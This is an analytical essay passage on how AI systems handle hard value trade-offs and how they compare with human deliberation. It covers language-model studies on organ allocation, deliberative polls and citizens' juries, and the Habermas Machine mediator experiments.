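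### Should the machine halt and ask?

Chang proposes a simpler arrangement in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). According to Wang, she argues that machines that make choices for us and share our values should face hard choices too, and that a machine facing one should stop and wait for human input. She draws on Bryce Goodman, who argued in 2021 that hard choices set a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions.

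Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify whether she means language models or systems that act directly, such as driving software, and that Goodman discusses only some kinds of machine learning. Wang also says Chang doesn't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices when we never required this of earlier software. Chang defines hard choices in terms of an agent's reasons, but Wang holds that no current AI responds to reasons. Finally, Wang argues that a car that stopped to consult its passenger at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous.

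The last objection is decisive for cars but matters little for public policy, where there is usually time to ask people. A system that advised on liver rules could reject C, explain that the choice between A and B depends on how much equality is worth, and leave that question to a mini-public. But the system would have to identify the choice as hard before it could halt, so Chang's proposal depends on first solving the Identification Problem.

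### Does the argument reach language models?

Wang accepts that his argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models. A model that compares Lisbon and Barcelona as holiday destinations is predicting text, in effect playing the part of someone deciding, and it has no stake in the holiday. It can also describe a choice as hard and explain why. But he maintains that no study has shown that language models can identify hard choices. Economic studies of models' behaviour assume complete preferences, and studies of dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, which also occur in easy choices. He adds that behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish a hard choice from equality or uncertainty.

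This conclusion is much weaker than the one about optimisers because it is about a lack of evidence, not a structural limit. A researcher could partly test it by giving a model the small-improvement test on A and D, with "neither is better" as a permitted answer. A model that answered "neither" both times might only be unsure, but so might a person who gave the same answers.

Wang also says it is hard to interpret what happens inside a language model as weighing values. But there is now some evidence that language models contain something that works a little like weights, even if the models have no stake in the outcome. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) assigned each value a position in the internal activations of five models, and used the difference between two positions to predict which value would take priority in a conflict. The predictions scored between 0.69 and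 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shifting the activations in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values tested.

### Who gets the kidney

The most detailed comparison with people comes from organ allocation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models simplified cases in which two patients need the same kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer systems have since surpassed all four.

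One experiment used eight patient profiles that varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (good, or skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants compared all 28 possible pairs, and so did 30 runs of each model. People and models agreed on the top two profiles and the bottom two. But people tended to put age before drinking, while many models put drinking first.

The models also combined the attributes more rigidly. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the patients' health and drinking habits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Economists call a ranking *lexicographic* when one attribute always decides and the others only break ties. A lexicographic ranking of the liver rules that gives priority to deaths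 would put A first however wide the regional gap became. Such a ranking is complete, so it excludes hard choices, as a weighted sum does, and it also excludes compromise.

A second set of cases came from research on unstable moral preferences, which compared 150 people's choices between two transplant patients with 30 answers from each model per question. When one patient was better on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and the models did too. When people were divided, most models often favoured the patient most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with the majority is not a mistake if the two patients are on a par, but a hospital that used such a model would be adopting priorities that most of these respondents didn't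 share.

To measure indecision, Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models rarely did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others. The models remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Coin flips are an imperfect measure of indecision because they are a natural way to settle a tie, but someone who finds a choice hard in the strict sense may refuse to flip a coin.

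The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In 14 simpler cases, minority answers made up 17.3% of human responses but only 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's. This compares many people with repeated runs of one model, and a single person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an institution would probably consult one system repeatedly. That system's priorities would then decide every case, whereas different people would have produced some variety.

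Training on human decisions helped somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions from each person. With the coin available, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people were undecided. Some of this error probably reflects disagreement between people, since a small neural network trained only on these data reached just 67%.

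### Difficult ratings and uniform choices

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu of Harvard's Allen Lab tested whether models that rate a choice as difficult also behave as if it were. They preregistered the experiment and ran it 15 times each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek V3 in April 2025. The method comes from research on people and relies on a distinction between "sacred" values, such as human safety, and secular ones, such as profit.

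A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as worker safety against higher production. A routine trade-off involves two secular values, such as better pay and a shorter commute. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when a chief executive can afford to make a factory safer or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

| Trade-off | Mean difficulty rating | Chose Option 1 | Chose the midpoint | Chose Option 2 |
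|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

In the earlier research, people found tragic trade-offs harder than routine ones and split roughly evenly between the options. The models rated the two types about equally difficult, with large differences between models. GPT-4o matched the human pattern of ratings in 13 of its 15 runs, and Claude in only one. But in 52 of the 60 tragic cases, the models chose the same side, worker safety or flood prevention. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models are more certain than people, and that people may trust them too much because they describe the choices as difficult.

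The models leaned the same way in taboo and tragic trade-offs, but less firmly in the tragic ones. They answered on a sliding scale, with lower numbers closer to Option 1, and averaged 1.48 in taboo trade-offs and 2.65 in tragic ones. They favoured Option 1 in every type of trade-off where they took a side. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of its open-weight models tended to prefer the first option on a menu, so the order of the options may explain some of the agreement.

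### When models can decline to choose

Other experiments have found much more indecision. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) tested AI models on conflicts between values in the design of AI systems, such as fairness against privacy, in medical, banking, marketing and streaming settings. They screened 23 models and compared 15 with published answers from up to 607 people in a US-representative sample and 140 AI practitioners. The priorities of the eight models with the most stable answers correlated with those of both groups at 0.80 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But when fairness conflicted with privacy, two Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's phi-4 expressed no clear preference in more than half of their answers.

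The models' stated priorities also didn't reliably predict their later decisions. They generally put fairness and privacy above performance when asked about the values directly, but when Yamani and colleagues had them rank specific software requirements, performance came first or second in three of the four settings. These results aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the amount of each value at stake may differ between the tasks. Still, asking a model whether it values equality more than survival isn't a safe way to predict what rule it would propose for allocating livers.

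The replies a model is allowed to give strongly affect the preferences it reports. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences. It concludes that forced choices often hide uncertainty or indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the pairwise choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of further choices, and 92.1% of those about policy. This predictability resembles the completeness that Wang attributes to optimisers but does not establish it, since someone forced to choose between two options may pick the same one every time and still believe that neither is better.

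Language models can work with incomplete preferences that are given to them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models computed several standard kinds of allocation at least as accurately when people's preference lists were cut short. Noticing that two options are unranked is a different task, because nothing in the input shows that a ranking is missing.

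A model that can rank every pair of options may still give unstable advice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found near-perfect completeness for most models, but their choices violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option shouldn't change how two others compare. Such a model might recommend rule A over rule B, then switch to B when someone adds a dominated rule, C.

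## What does human deliberation produce, and how reliable is it as a standard?

Anyone who tests an AI's proposal against human deliberation has to specify which deliberation, because both the participants and the output vary. Some formats produce a record of changed opinions, some produce recommendations, and some produce a bargain between interest groups.

### Polls, assemblies and negotiations

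A deliberative poll measures how opinions change when a random sample of people learn about an issue and discuss it:

1. The organisers survey the sample.
2. Participants receive balanced briefing material.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other.
4. They answer the same survey again.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll led by James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method, brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, using material that experts from both parties had vetted (Bzdek, *Can deliberation save democracy?*, 2026). A deliberative poll does not produce a joint recommendation (Scottish Health Council, *Citizens Jury Literature Review*, 2017). A poll on the four liver rules might show support for B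 rising from 30% to 45%, but the participants would not have adopted B or any other rule as a group.

A citizens' assembly does ask its members, usually chosen by lot, to agree on something. A smaller version, the citizens' jury, typically has 12 to 24 members who meet for three to five days, according to *Do consumer voices in health-care citizens' juries matter?*

In *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recorded an assembly of 19 MIT students on how to make the campus more sustainable. On the first day, the students shared experiences, discussed readings and prepared questions. On the second, they questioned four experts, drafted recommendations, commented on each other's drafts and took a preliminary vote. After a six-day break, they consulted seven experts, revised the drafts and voted again.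 Recommendations needed the support of at least 80% of the students to pass, and the 16 of 29 that did went to the university's sustainability office.

In a stakeholder negotiation, the interested parties bargain over a text and, if they succeed, produce a compromise that each can accept. Colorado's law on AI in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, has led to several rounds of such talks. Members of an earlier state task force divided into public-interest and industry groups and found little to agree on, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. In October 2025 the governor convened a new working group without elected officials, as Colorado Politics reported in *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). Saunders and Furman (2026), in *From pause to progress*, credit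 the group's five months of structured talks with focusing the work, though they had called for the process themselves.

In October 2025, 202 randomly selected people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in a deliberative poll on the same law's proposals, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll and the working group are different benchmarks because the poll estimates what the public would think if it were better informed, while the working group's talks show what organised interests will accept. Citizens' juries often exclude people with a direct interest in the question. For example, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, turned away health professionals and anyone with a special interest.

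An AI's proposal could do better than a negotiated compromise but worse than a jury's recommendation, or the reverse. If hospitals negotiated a rule for allocating donor livers that protected small transplant programmes, a randomly selected jury might see no value in that protection and prefer an AI's rule without it, but the hospitals might refuse to cooperate with the AI's rule. Habermas's requirement that affected people take part favours the negotiation as a benchmark if patients are among the negotiators.

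### How the United States changed its kidney rule

Affected parties also write the US organ rules. Congress delegated this task to OPTN, an organisation of transplant centres, organ procurement organisations and laboratories. Weimer (2025) notes in *Negotiating Values* that delegating it makes it easier for legislators to avoid blame. Debate over the kidney rule lasted from about 2004 to 2014. Hendrix (2023) published a discussion, *Voices in the Code*, in which David Robinson, who wrote a book about the reform, explains what happened.

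The first formula was designed to maximise "life years from transplant", or LYFT, the extra years a patient would probably live with a new kidney rather than on dialysis. Younger patients usually gain more years. Under LYFT, people in their twenties would have received 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and the share for people in their fifties would have fallen by about half.

In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors met in Dallas to discuss the plan. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with a genetic kidney disease, argued that he had looked after himself for decades and that LYFT would punish him for not needing a kidney sooner. The formula would also have favoured patients who were healthier to begin with, and those patients were more likely to be wealthy and white. Many other patients and advocates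 called the plan unfair, and the reformers abandoned it.

The next proposal would have left everyone's chance of getting a kidney roughly unchanged, but matched the youngest and healthiest kidneys with the youngest and healthiest patients. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes a version in which the youngest 20% of kidneys would go to the youngest 20% of recipients, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act.

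Robinson calls the rule that took effect in 2014 a "messy compromise". The rule increased the total benefit from transplants without greatly changing each age group's chances. It also began counting waiting time from when a patient first needs dialysis, even if they join the list later. Previously, waiting time counted from when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people with good access to care, who were more often white. After the change, transplant rates for patients of different races on the list moved closer together.

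Compared with LYFT, the compromise gave up some years of life to protect older patients' chances. Neither rule is better on both counts, so the reform doesn't prove that deliberation found a better one. But the meetings raised objections that a single-objective formula had left out, and they changed what people thought was fair. Robinson found that participants gradually influenced one another, though he had expected public input to be a raw material that officials collect and measure. A survey at the start could have missed the views participants held by the end.

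The process also overlooked some issues. The participants focused on who moves from the waiting list to the operating room, not on who gets onto the list. Geography scarcely appears in the documents from the debate, though a patient's chances could differ manyfold from one state to another. It came up later, in a 2017 lawsuit by a New York patient who needed a lung. The organisation that runs the matching system then replaced fixed territories with circles like those in the later liver rule.

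### What makes people change their minds

Participants in America in One Room moved away from the partisan extremes and became less hostile to the other party, compared with a control group that answered the same questions without attending (Fishkin et al., *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021).

A control group shows how much opinions would have changed without the event, for example because of the news. Stanford's 2025 poll on AI policy had a control group of 273 people for its national sample and one of 67 for Colorado. If support for a proposal rose by five points among both participants and the control group, the rise couldn't be attributed to the event. But this design can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the discussion, because participants receive both.

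Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, tried to separate the effects of information and deliberation by surveying 47 members of three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms at four stages. On one measure of support for wind power, which ran from −12 to 12, the average fell by 3.11 points on the day the jurors heard evidence, by 0.02 in the two or three weeks before they met again, and by 0.81 on the day they deliberated, so most of the change came before the formal discussion.

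A briefing paper may not be able to replace the meeting. The jurors had already talked among themselves on the first day, and Thompson and colleagues suspect that the jurors listened more carefully because they expected to have to defend their views. The researchers also cite a 2011 Irish mini-public in which people who only received the information pack changed their opinions less than those who also deliberated.

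A jury's vote total can stay the same even when several jurors change their minds. In one of the two juries that Tully and colleagues ran on patient records, 14 of the 17 jurors wanted university researchers to have access before the event, and 14 did afterwards, but three had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes.

### Unequal influence, like-minded groups and framing

People can change their minds for bad reasons, such as pressure to agree with the majority. *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room* reports that deliberation in criminal trials reverses the jury's initial majority in only one case in ten. This suggests that a panel's verdict depends heavily on who happens to be on it, though it doesn't prove that majorities have too much influence, since they may often be right.

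Influence is also unequal before anyone speaks, because attending meetings takes time and money that the people most affected by a policy may not have. Robinson says that organisers of participatory budgeting in Brazil have had good results from providing childcare and food, but that the transplant community did not handle this problem particularly well. Useful ideas can get lost too. In the transcripts of the MIT assembly, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found 13 distinct, workable suggestions that never became recommendations.

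*Group polarisation* occurs when people who already lean the same way become more extreme after talking to each other. One of the Scottish juries met in Helensburgh, near a proposed wind farm. Most of the recruits who didn't turn up were moderate supporters of wind energy, so the jury had few advocates. Its average support for wind power fell from 0.43 to −8.21, and the one juror who favoured wind farms said they felt like "the only one". But the jury lost 7 of those 8.64 points on the day of evidence, and some jurors became more supportive, so conversation among like-minded people can't explain the whole shift. Thompson and colleagues also cite research that found a facilitator can prevent polarisation.

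How organisers put the question also matters. In the first of the juries on patient records, nine of the 17 jurors voted to give patients some choice over the use of their records, and eight voted only to have the health service publish its plans. All 17 then had to choose between an opt-in and an opt-out, and 16 chose the opt-out. In the closing questionnaire, which listed all these options together, 13 chose the opt-out. Support for letting patients choose could therefore look like a bare majority or near unanimity, depending on the vote, though some jurors may have changed their minds between votes.

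Whoever selects the witnesses has similar power. Roberts et al. (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, warn that mini-publics can be highly susceptible to manipulation if organisers don't handle witnesses and evidence appropriately. Tully and colleagues had an independent panel review the choice of witnesses and much of the material. A few jurors still perceived bias, and one saw the uneven quality of the presentations as a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury.

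### Do separate panels reach the same verdict?

Researchers rarely give the same question to several panels. Thompson and colleagues criticise earlier work for studying isolated mini-publics, which can't show whether another sample of citizens would have reached similar opinions. Unless we know how much panels differ from each other, we can't interpret a difference between a panel and an AI.

The two juries on patient records nearly repeated the same experiment. They had different members but the same region, programme and witnesses. The first voted 17–0 to let the health service create linked records for research and other purposes, and the second voted 13–4. In the closing questionnaires, jurors decided which of seven kinds of organisation should have access. The majorities agreed on five. They disagreed on local authorities planning care homes and a private company comparing deaths after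 surgery. Ten of the 17 jurors in the first jury said yes to each, but only six in the second did. If jurors voted independently, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

A second pair of juries had to trade accuracy directly against explainability, two objectives with no common measure. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry the same five-day programme. The jurors chose between three AI systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, C was more accurate than experts but gave no explanation, and B was in between on both. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose C, and for matching kidneys to patients, 33 did. In criminal justice, 15 chose A, 13 chose B and eight chose C. The two juries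 voted similarly in these three cases but differed over recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B.

Four Australian juries on childhood vaccination disagreed much more. In *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*, Degeling, Leask and colleagues (2023) asked the juries whether parents who don't vaccinate their children should face consequences, and which ones. The table shows the votes for and against.

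| Question | Canberra | Launceston | Cairns | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require vaccination, with a penalty | 7–6 | 9–0 | 13–1 | 13–0 |
| Withhold family payments | 2–11 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 11–2 |
| Bar children from early education | 5–8 | 9–0 | 7–7 | 6–7 |
| Allow conscientious objection | 13–0 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 3–10 |

All four juries wanted governments to try incentives or education before penalties, and the overriding view was that any burden should fall on parents rather than children. They agreed on these principles but not on which penalties or exemptions followed from them. However, conditions varied between the juries, which met over 13 months of the pandemic in places with different vaccination policies, and the researchers added a question about COVID vaccines after the first jury. The organisers also excluded people who opposed vaccination, so the juries may have differed less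 than unrestricted panels would have.

The Scottish juries also ended far apart, with average support for wind power at 0.87, −8.21 and 2.28. Thompson and colleagues chose the towns for their different experience of wind farms, so this result is better evidence of the effect of context than of whether different panels reach the same verdict.

The panels in the two closely matched pairs tended to agree when most jurors found one option clearly better and to diverge when opinion was more evenly divided. This pattern could arise because the choices were hard or because each panel was a small sample of a divided public. Either way, if one mini-public adopts rule B and an AI proposes A, a second mini-public might have proposed A. We therefore can't tell from a single panel's verdict whether the AI's proposal falls outside the range that human panels would produce.

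### Two indices of deliberative quality

Another approach is to judge how well people deliberated instead of what they decided. The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 for parliamentary debates, scores what people say. Coders read a transcript and pick out each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. They then record:

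- whether the speaker could take part without interruption
- how fully the speaker justified the demand
- whether the speaker appealed to a group's interest or to the common good
- how much respect the speaker showed for the groups affected and for opposing arguments
- whether the speaker offered a compromise

"We should adopt A" scores low on justification. Adding "because it results in 20 fewer deaths a year than B" raises the score, because the speaker has now given a reason and connected it to the demand. But the coders don't check whether the reason is true, so a courteous, well-argued speech for the dominated rule C could get a high score even if it relied on false mortality figures. The index also can't measure what silent members thought or whether anyone was persuaded.

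The Deliberative Reason Index, which Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues developed, uses surveys instead of transcripts. Each participant rates how far they agree with a list of considerations, such as "where patients live should not affect their chances", and ranks the policy options. The calculation compares participants two at a time:

1. Calculate the correlation r between the two people's ratings of the considerations.
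2. Calculate the correlation p between their rankings of the options.
3. Calculate the inconsistency, |r − p| / √2, which is the distance from the line where r and p are equal.
4. Average the inconsistency over the pairs and rescale it, so that a higher index means more consistency.

The index is based on the idea that two people should agree about a policy to about the same extent that they agree about the reasons. If their agreement is 0.8 on reasons (r) and 0.7 on policy (p), the inconsistency is only about 0.07. If p is −0.5 instead, it is about 0.92, because they reach opposing conclusions from nearly the same reasons. Researchers can calculate the index before and after deliberation to see whether a group has become more consistent.

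A high score doesn't require consensus. Two camps that disagree about both the reasons and the rules can be perfectly consistent, so the index can't select a rule for them. The score also depends on which considerations the researchers put on the list, and it can't show whether argument or social pressure made the group more consistent. A jury would get the highest possible score if every member believed the same false mortality figures, gave identical ratings and ranked C first.

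## Do people prefer compromises drafted by AI to those drafted by people?

One direct test is to give a group two drafts of a common position, one by an AI mediator and one by a person, and ask the members which they prefer. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. The members preferred the AI's draft 56% of the time, a narrow margin over human mediators who were not professionals. The task was also to express a group's position on a public question, not to decide how much of one objective to give up for another.

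### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The system works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other. Each question takes around 15 minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions average 65 words and usually include a reason.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements. The developers had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
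3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank those too.
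7. The members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

The second model is a *reward model*, meaning a model that scores texts by how much people are likely to approve of them. It learned from rankings by earlier participants, which the developers split into pairs. For each person, it gives statement s a score r(s), and the scores translate into a probability:

probability of preferring s to t = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s)))

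If two statements have the same score, the probability is 50%. If s leads by one point, it is about 73%.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins, and if none does, the method applies a further procedure. Near-duplicates can't split the vote. Suppose three of five members each rank a different one of three almost identical drafts first, while the other two rank a rival first. The rival would win a count of first choices, but each of the similar drafts would beat it 3–2 head to head.

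An earlier version of the system, from 2022, combined predicted scores instead of rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this method assumes the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. People can also exploit it by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft. Rankings avoid the assumption but lose information, because a member who finds a draft intolerable counts the same as one who slightly prefers the alternative.

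### The contest with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, but only 439 of them took part in the comparison with human mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each one their group preferred, up to about half their base pay. They took several minutes to write a statement, while the AI took seconds.

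In each round, the members saw one statement from the AI and one from their mediator, with no critiques or revisions. They preferred the AI's statement by 56% to 44% in the raw data. The probability of preferring it, estimated with a statistical model, was 57.5%, plus or minus about four points. The members also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

Length explains only part of the preference. The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements did better, but people still endorsed the AI's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view,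 although the paper's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the AI's strengths.

A professional mediator might well have done better than the AI, and so might a current AI system. The researchers collected these data in 2023 with models based on Chinchilla, a 2022 model. But newer models don't automatically do better at this task. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their system outperformed a version that only prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model. In 2026 they attributed this mainly to the reward model's training on people's preferences. A general chatbot asked for a compromise has had no such training, so the 56% is a poor guide to how it would perform.

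### What the critiques changed

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued the second draft more because they had worked on it. To check, the researchers had 50 new groups write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the system, one that received the critiques and one that didn't. The groups still preferred the statements that used their critiques.

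Critiques also gave the minority more influence on the text. To measure this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then modelled each statement's position as a mixture:

statement's position = m × minority's position + (1 − m) × majority's position

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. Their views had a weight m of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the revision moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

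The measure is rough, since the positions of members' written opinions account for only about 41% of the variation in their own ratings of the issue. A vague statement could also fall between the two camps even if it contained no concession to either.

The members' views moved the other way, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in only 20% to 26%. The researchers measured how united each group was by the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and unanimity scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after the AI-mediated rounds. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

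People's views did not converge in 75 groups that read and rated each other's written opinions without a mediator. But the mediator may not have needed to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. They suggest that the cause may be the procedure, in which a mediator deals privately with each person and then proposes a common text. If so, people might slightly prefer the AI's drafts but end up no more united than they would with a competent human mediator.

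### A citizens' assembly without witnesses

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. To test the system on a sample closer to the UK population, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. They recruited 200 people who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The assembly met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023, and every small group discussed the same nine questions.

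Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine issues. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, which were towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit didn't change.

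The assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase. This is an important omission, because most of the change in opinion in the Scottish wind farm juries came on the day of evidence. Participants in the assembly could have changed their views because of each other's arguments or because of how the AI worded the drafts. Tessler and colleagues tested the second possibility and found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards agreement and how many members moved that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but a lean that affected every group equally would be hard to detect by comparing groups.

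### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who calls consensus unattainable in his later work. People who deliberate must be open to agreement, but a discussion can properly end without it. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine can succeed only by reaching an agreement, which rules out discovering that some positions are irreconcilable.

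The objection overstates what happened in the experiments. The system always produces a statement, but members can rate it badly, and more than 60% of the groups in the set described above were still not unanimous afterwards. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". In their 2026 paper, they add that an AI could draft an agenda for further talks, listing where the group agrees and differs. These are reasonable uses, but the developers trained the system to maximise endorsement, so it will record a disagreement only if members are likely to prefer that to a text that smooths it over.

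Palomo Hernández also objects to how people take part. For each question, members write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues for using AI to strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

In reply, Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that privacy protects people from social pressure. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had affected the result. The researchers concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, which people may need in order to carry out what they agree. Some people are also reluctant to join a deliberation led by an AI. The existing data can't settle the dispute, because the groups without a mediator only rated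 each other's written opinions, and none of the experiments compared the system with a live conversation.

A third complaint is that an AI and its designers set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. As Palomo Hernández accepts, this is a fault of the experiment rather than the tool, since a group could choose its own questions.

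### A statement that everyone can sign

For decisions between incommensurable objectives, the more serious problem is that a statement can be popular without settling the trade-off. Suppose that in a group of five, two members favour liver rule A, one favours B and two favour D. All five could endorse a statement that the country should save as many lives as possible while giving every region a fair chance. They might prefer it to every other draft, even though it is compatible with any weight w on the regional gap. In experiments with simulated participants, groups likewise accepted policies stated in words easily but disagreed over budgets.

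Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their 2026 paper. The statements were informative in groups of five, but maximising endorsement among hundreds of people could produce short, bland ones. They suggest working in layers instead. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check, but a statement at any level could still leave out a conflict over w.

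Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more direct solution. Every draft would have to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the unresolved value conflicts. Members could trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge any that misrepresented them. A draft on liver allocation might record that everyone wants a smaller regional gap but that the group disagrees about whether narrowing it by one point is worth two deaths or five. Zaghouani offers the design as a blueprint for testing. It would make the disagreement visible, but the group would still have to choose a rule.

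Two other weaknesses matter more when a real decision is at stake. The system doesn't check facts, so it can turn a group's false beliefs into a persuasive statement. It also relies on people writing what they think. The 2026 paper warns that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who struggle to express themselves, and that participants may learn to manipulate the result by misrepresenting their opinions. A hospital with a transplant programme to protect would have both the motive and the skill to do this.

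The same paper opens with the US kidney reform as an example of the kind of deliberation AI might speed up. Faster drafting might have saved little time there, because the objections from patients and the federal government that changed the reform's direction weren't about wording.

### Compromises balanced between two views

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consensus from compromise. A household whose members want chicken, beef and lamb has a consensus that dinner should include meat. It reaches a compromise when it agrees to eat chicken tonight and the others another time. The Habermas Machine mainly looks for consensus, while a choice between liver rules requires a compromise.

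The study used pairs of opposing views about public places. In one pair, one person feels safe in a close-knit neighbourhood and suggests more streetlights, while the other feels unsafe in a local park in the evening and wants cameras and security. The language model Claude 3 Opus drafted compromises, including a scheme in which pairs of volunteers host evening activities in the park.

To balance the drafts, the researchers trained a separate model to score the *empathic similarity* between two texts, roughly how closely their emotional content matches. They scored each draft against both views and gave the scores back to Claude, which revised the draft. A draft is "empathically neutral" when its two scores are nearly equal.

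Fifty people rated the results. Each took on an assigned viewpoint, either the positive or the negative one, and scored five options for acceptability.

| Option | Rated most acceptable |
|---|---|
| The opposing person's own proposal | 0% |
| Draft from a single prompt | 5% |
| Draft from step-by-step reasoning | 18% |
| First draft revised with similarity scores | 37% |
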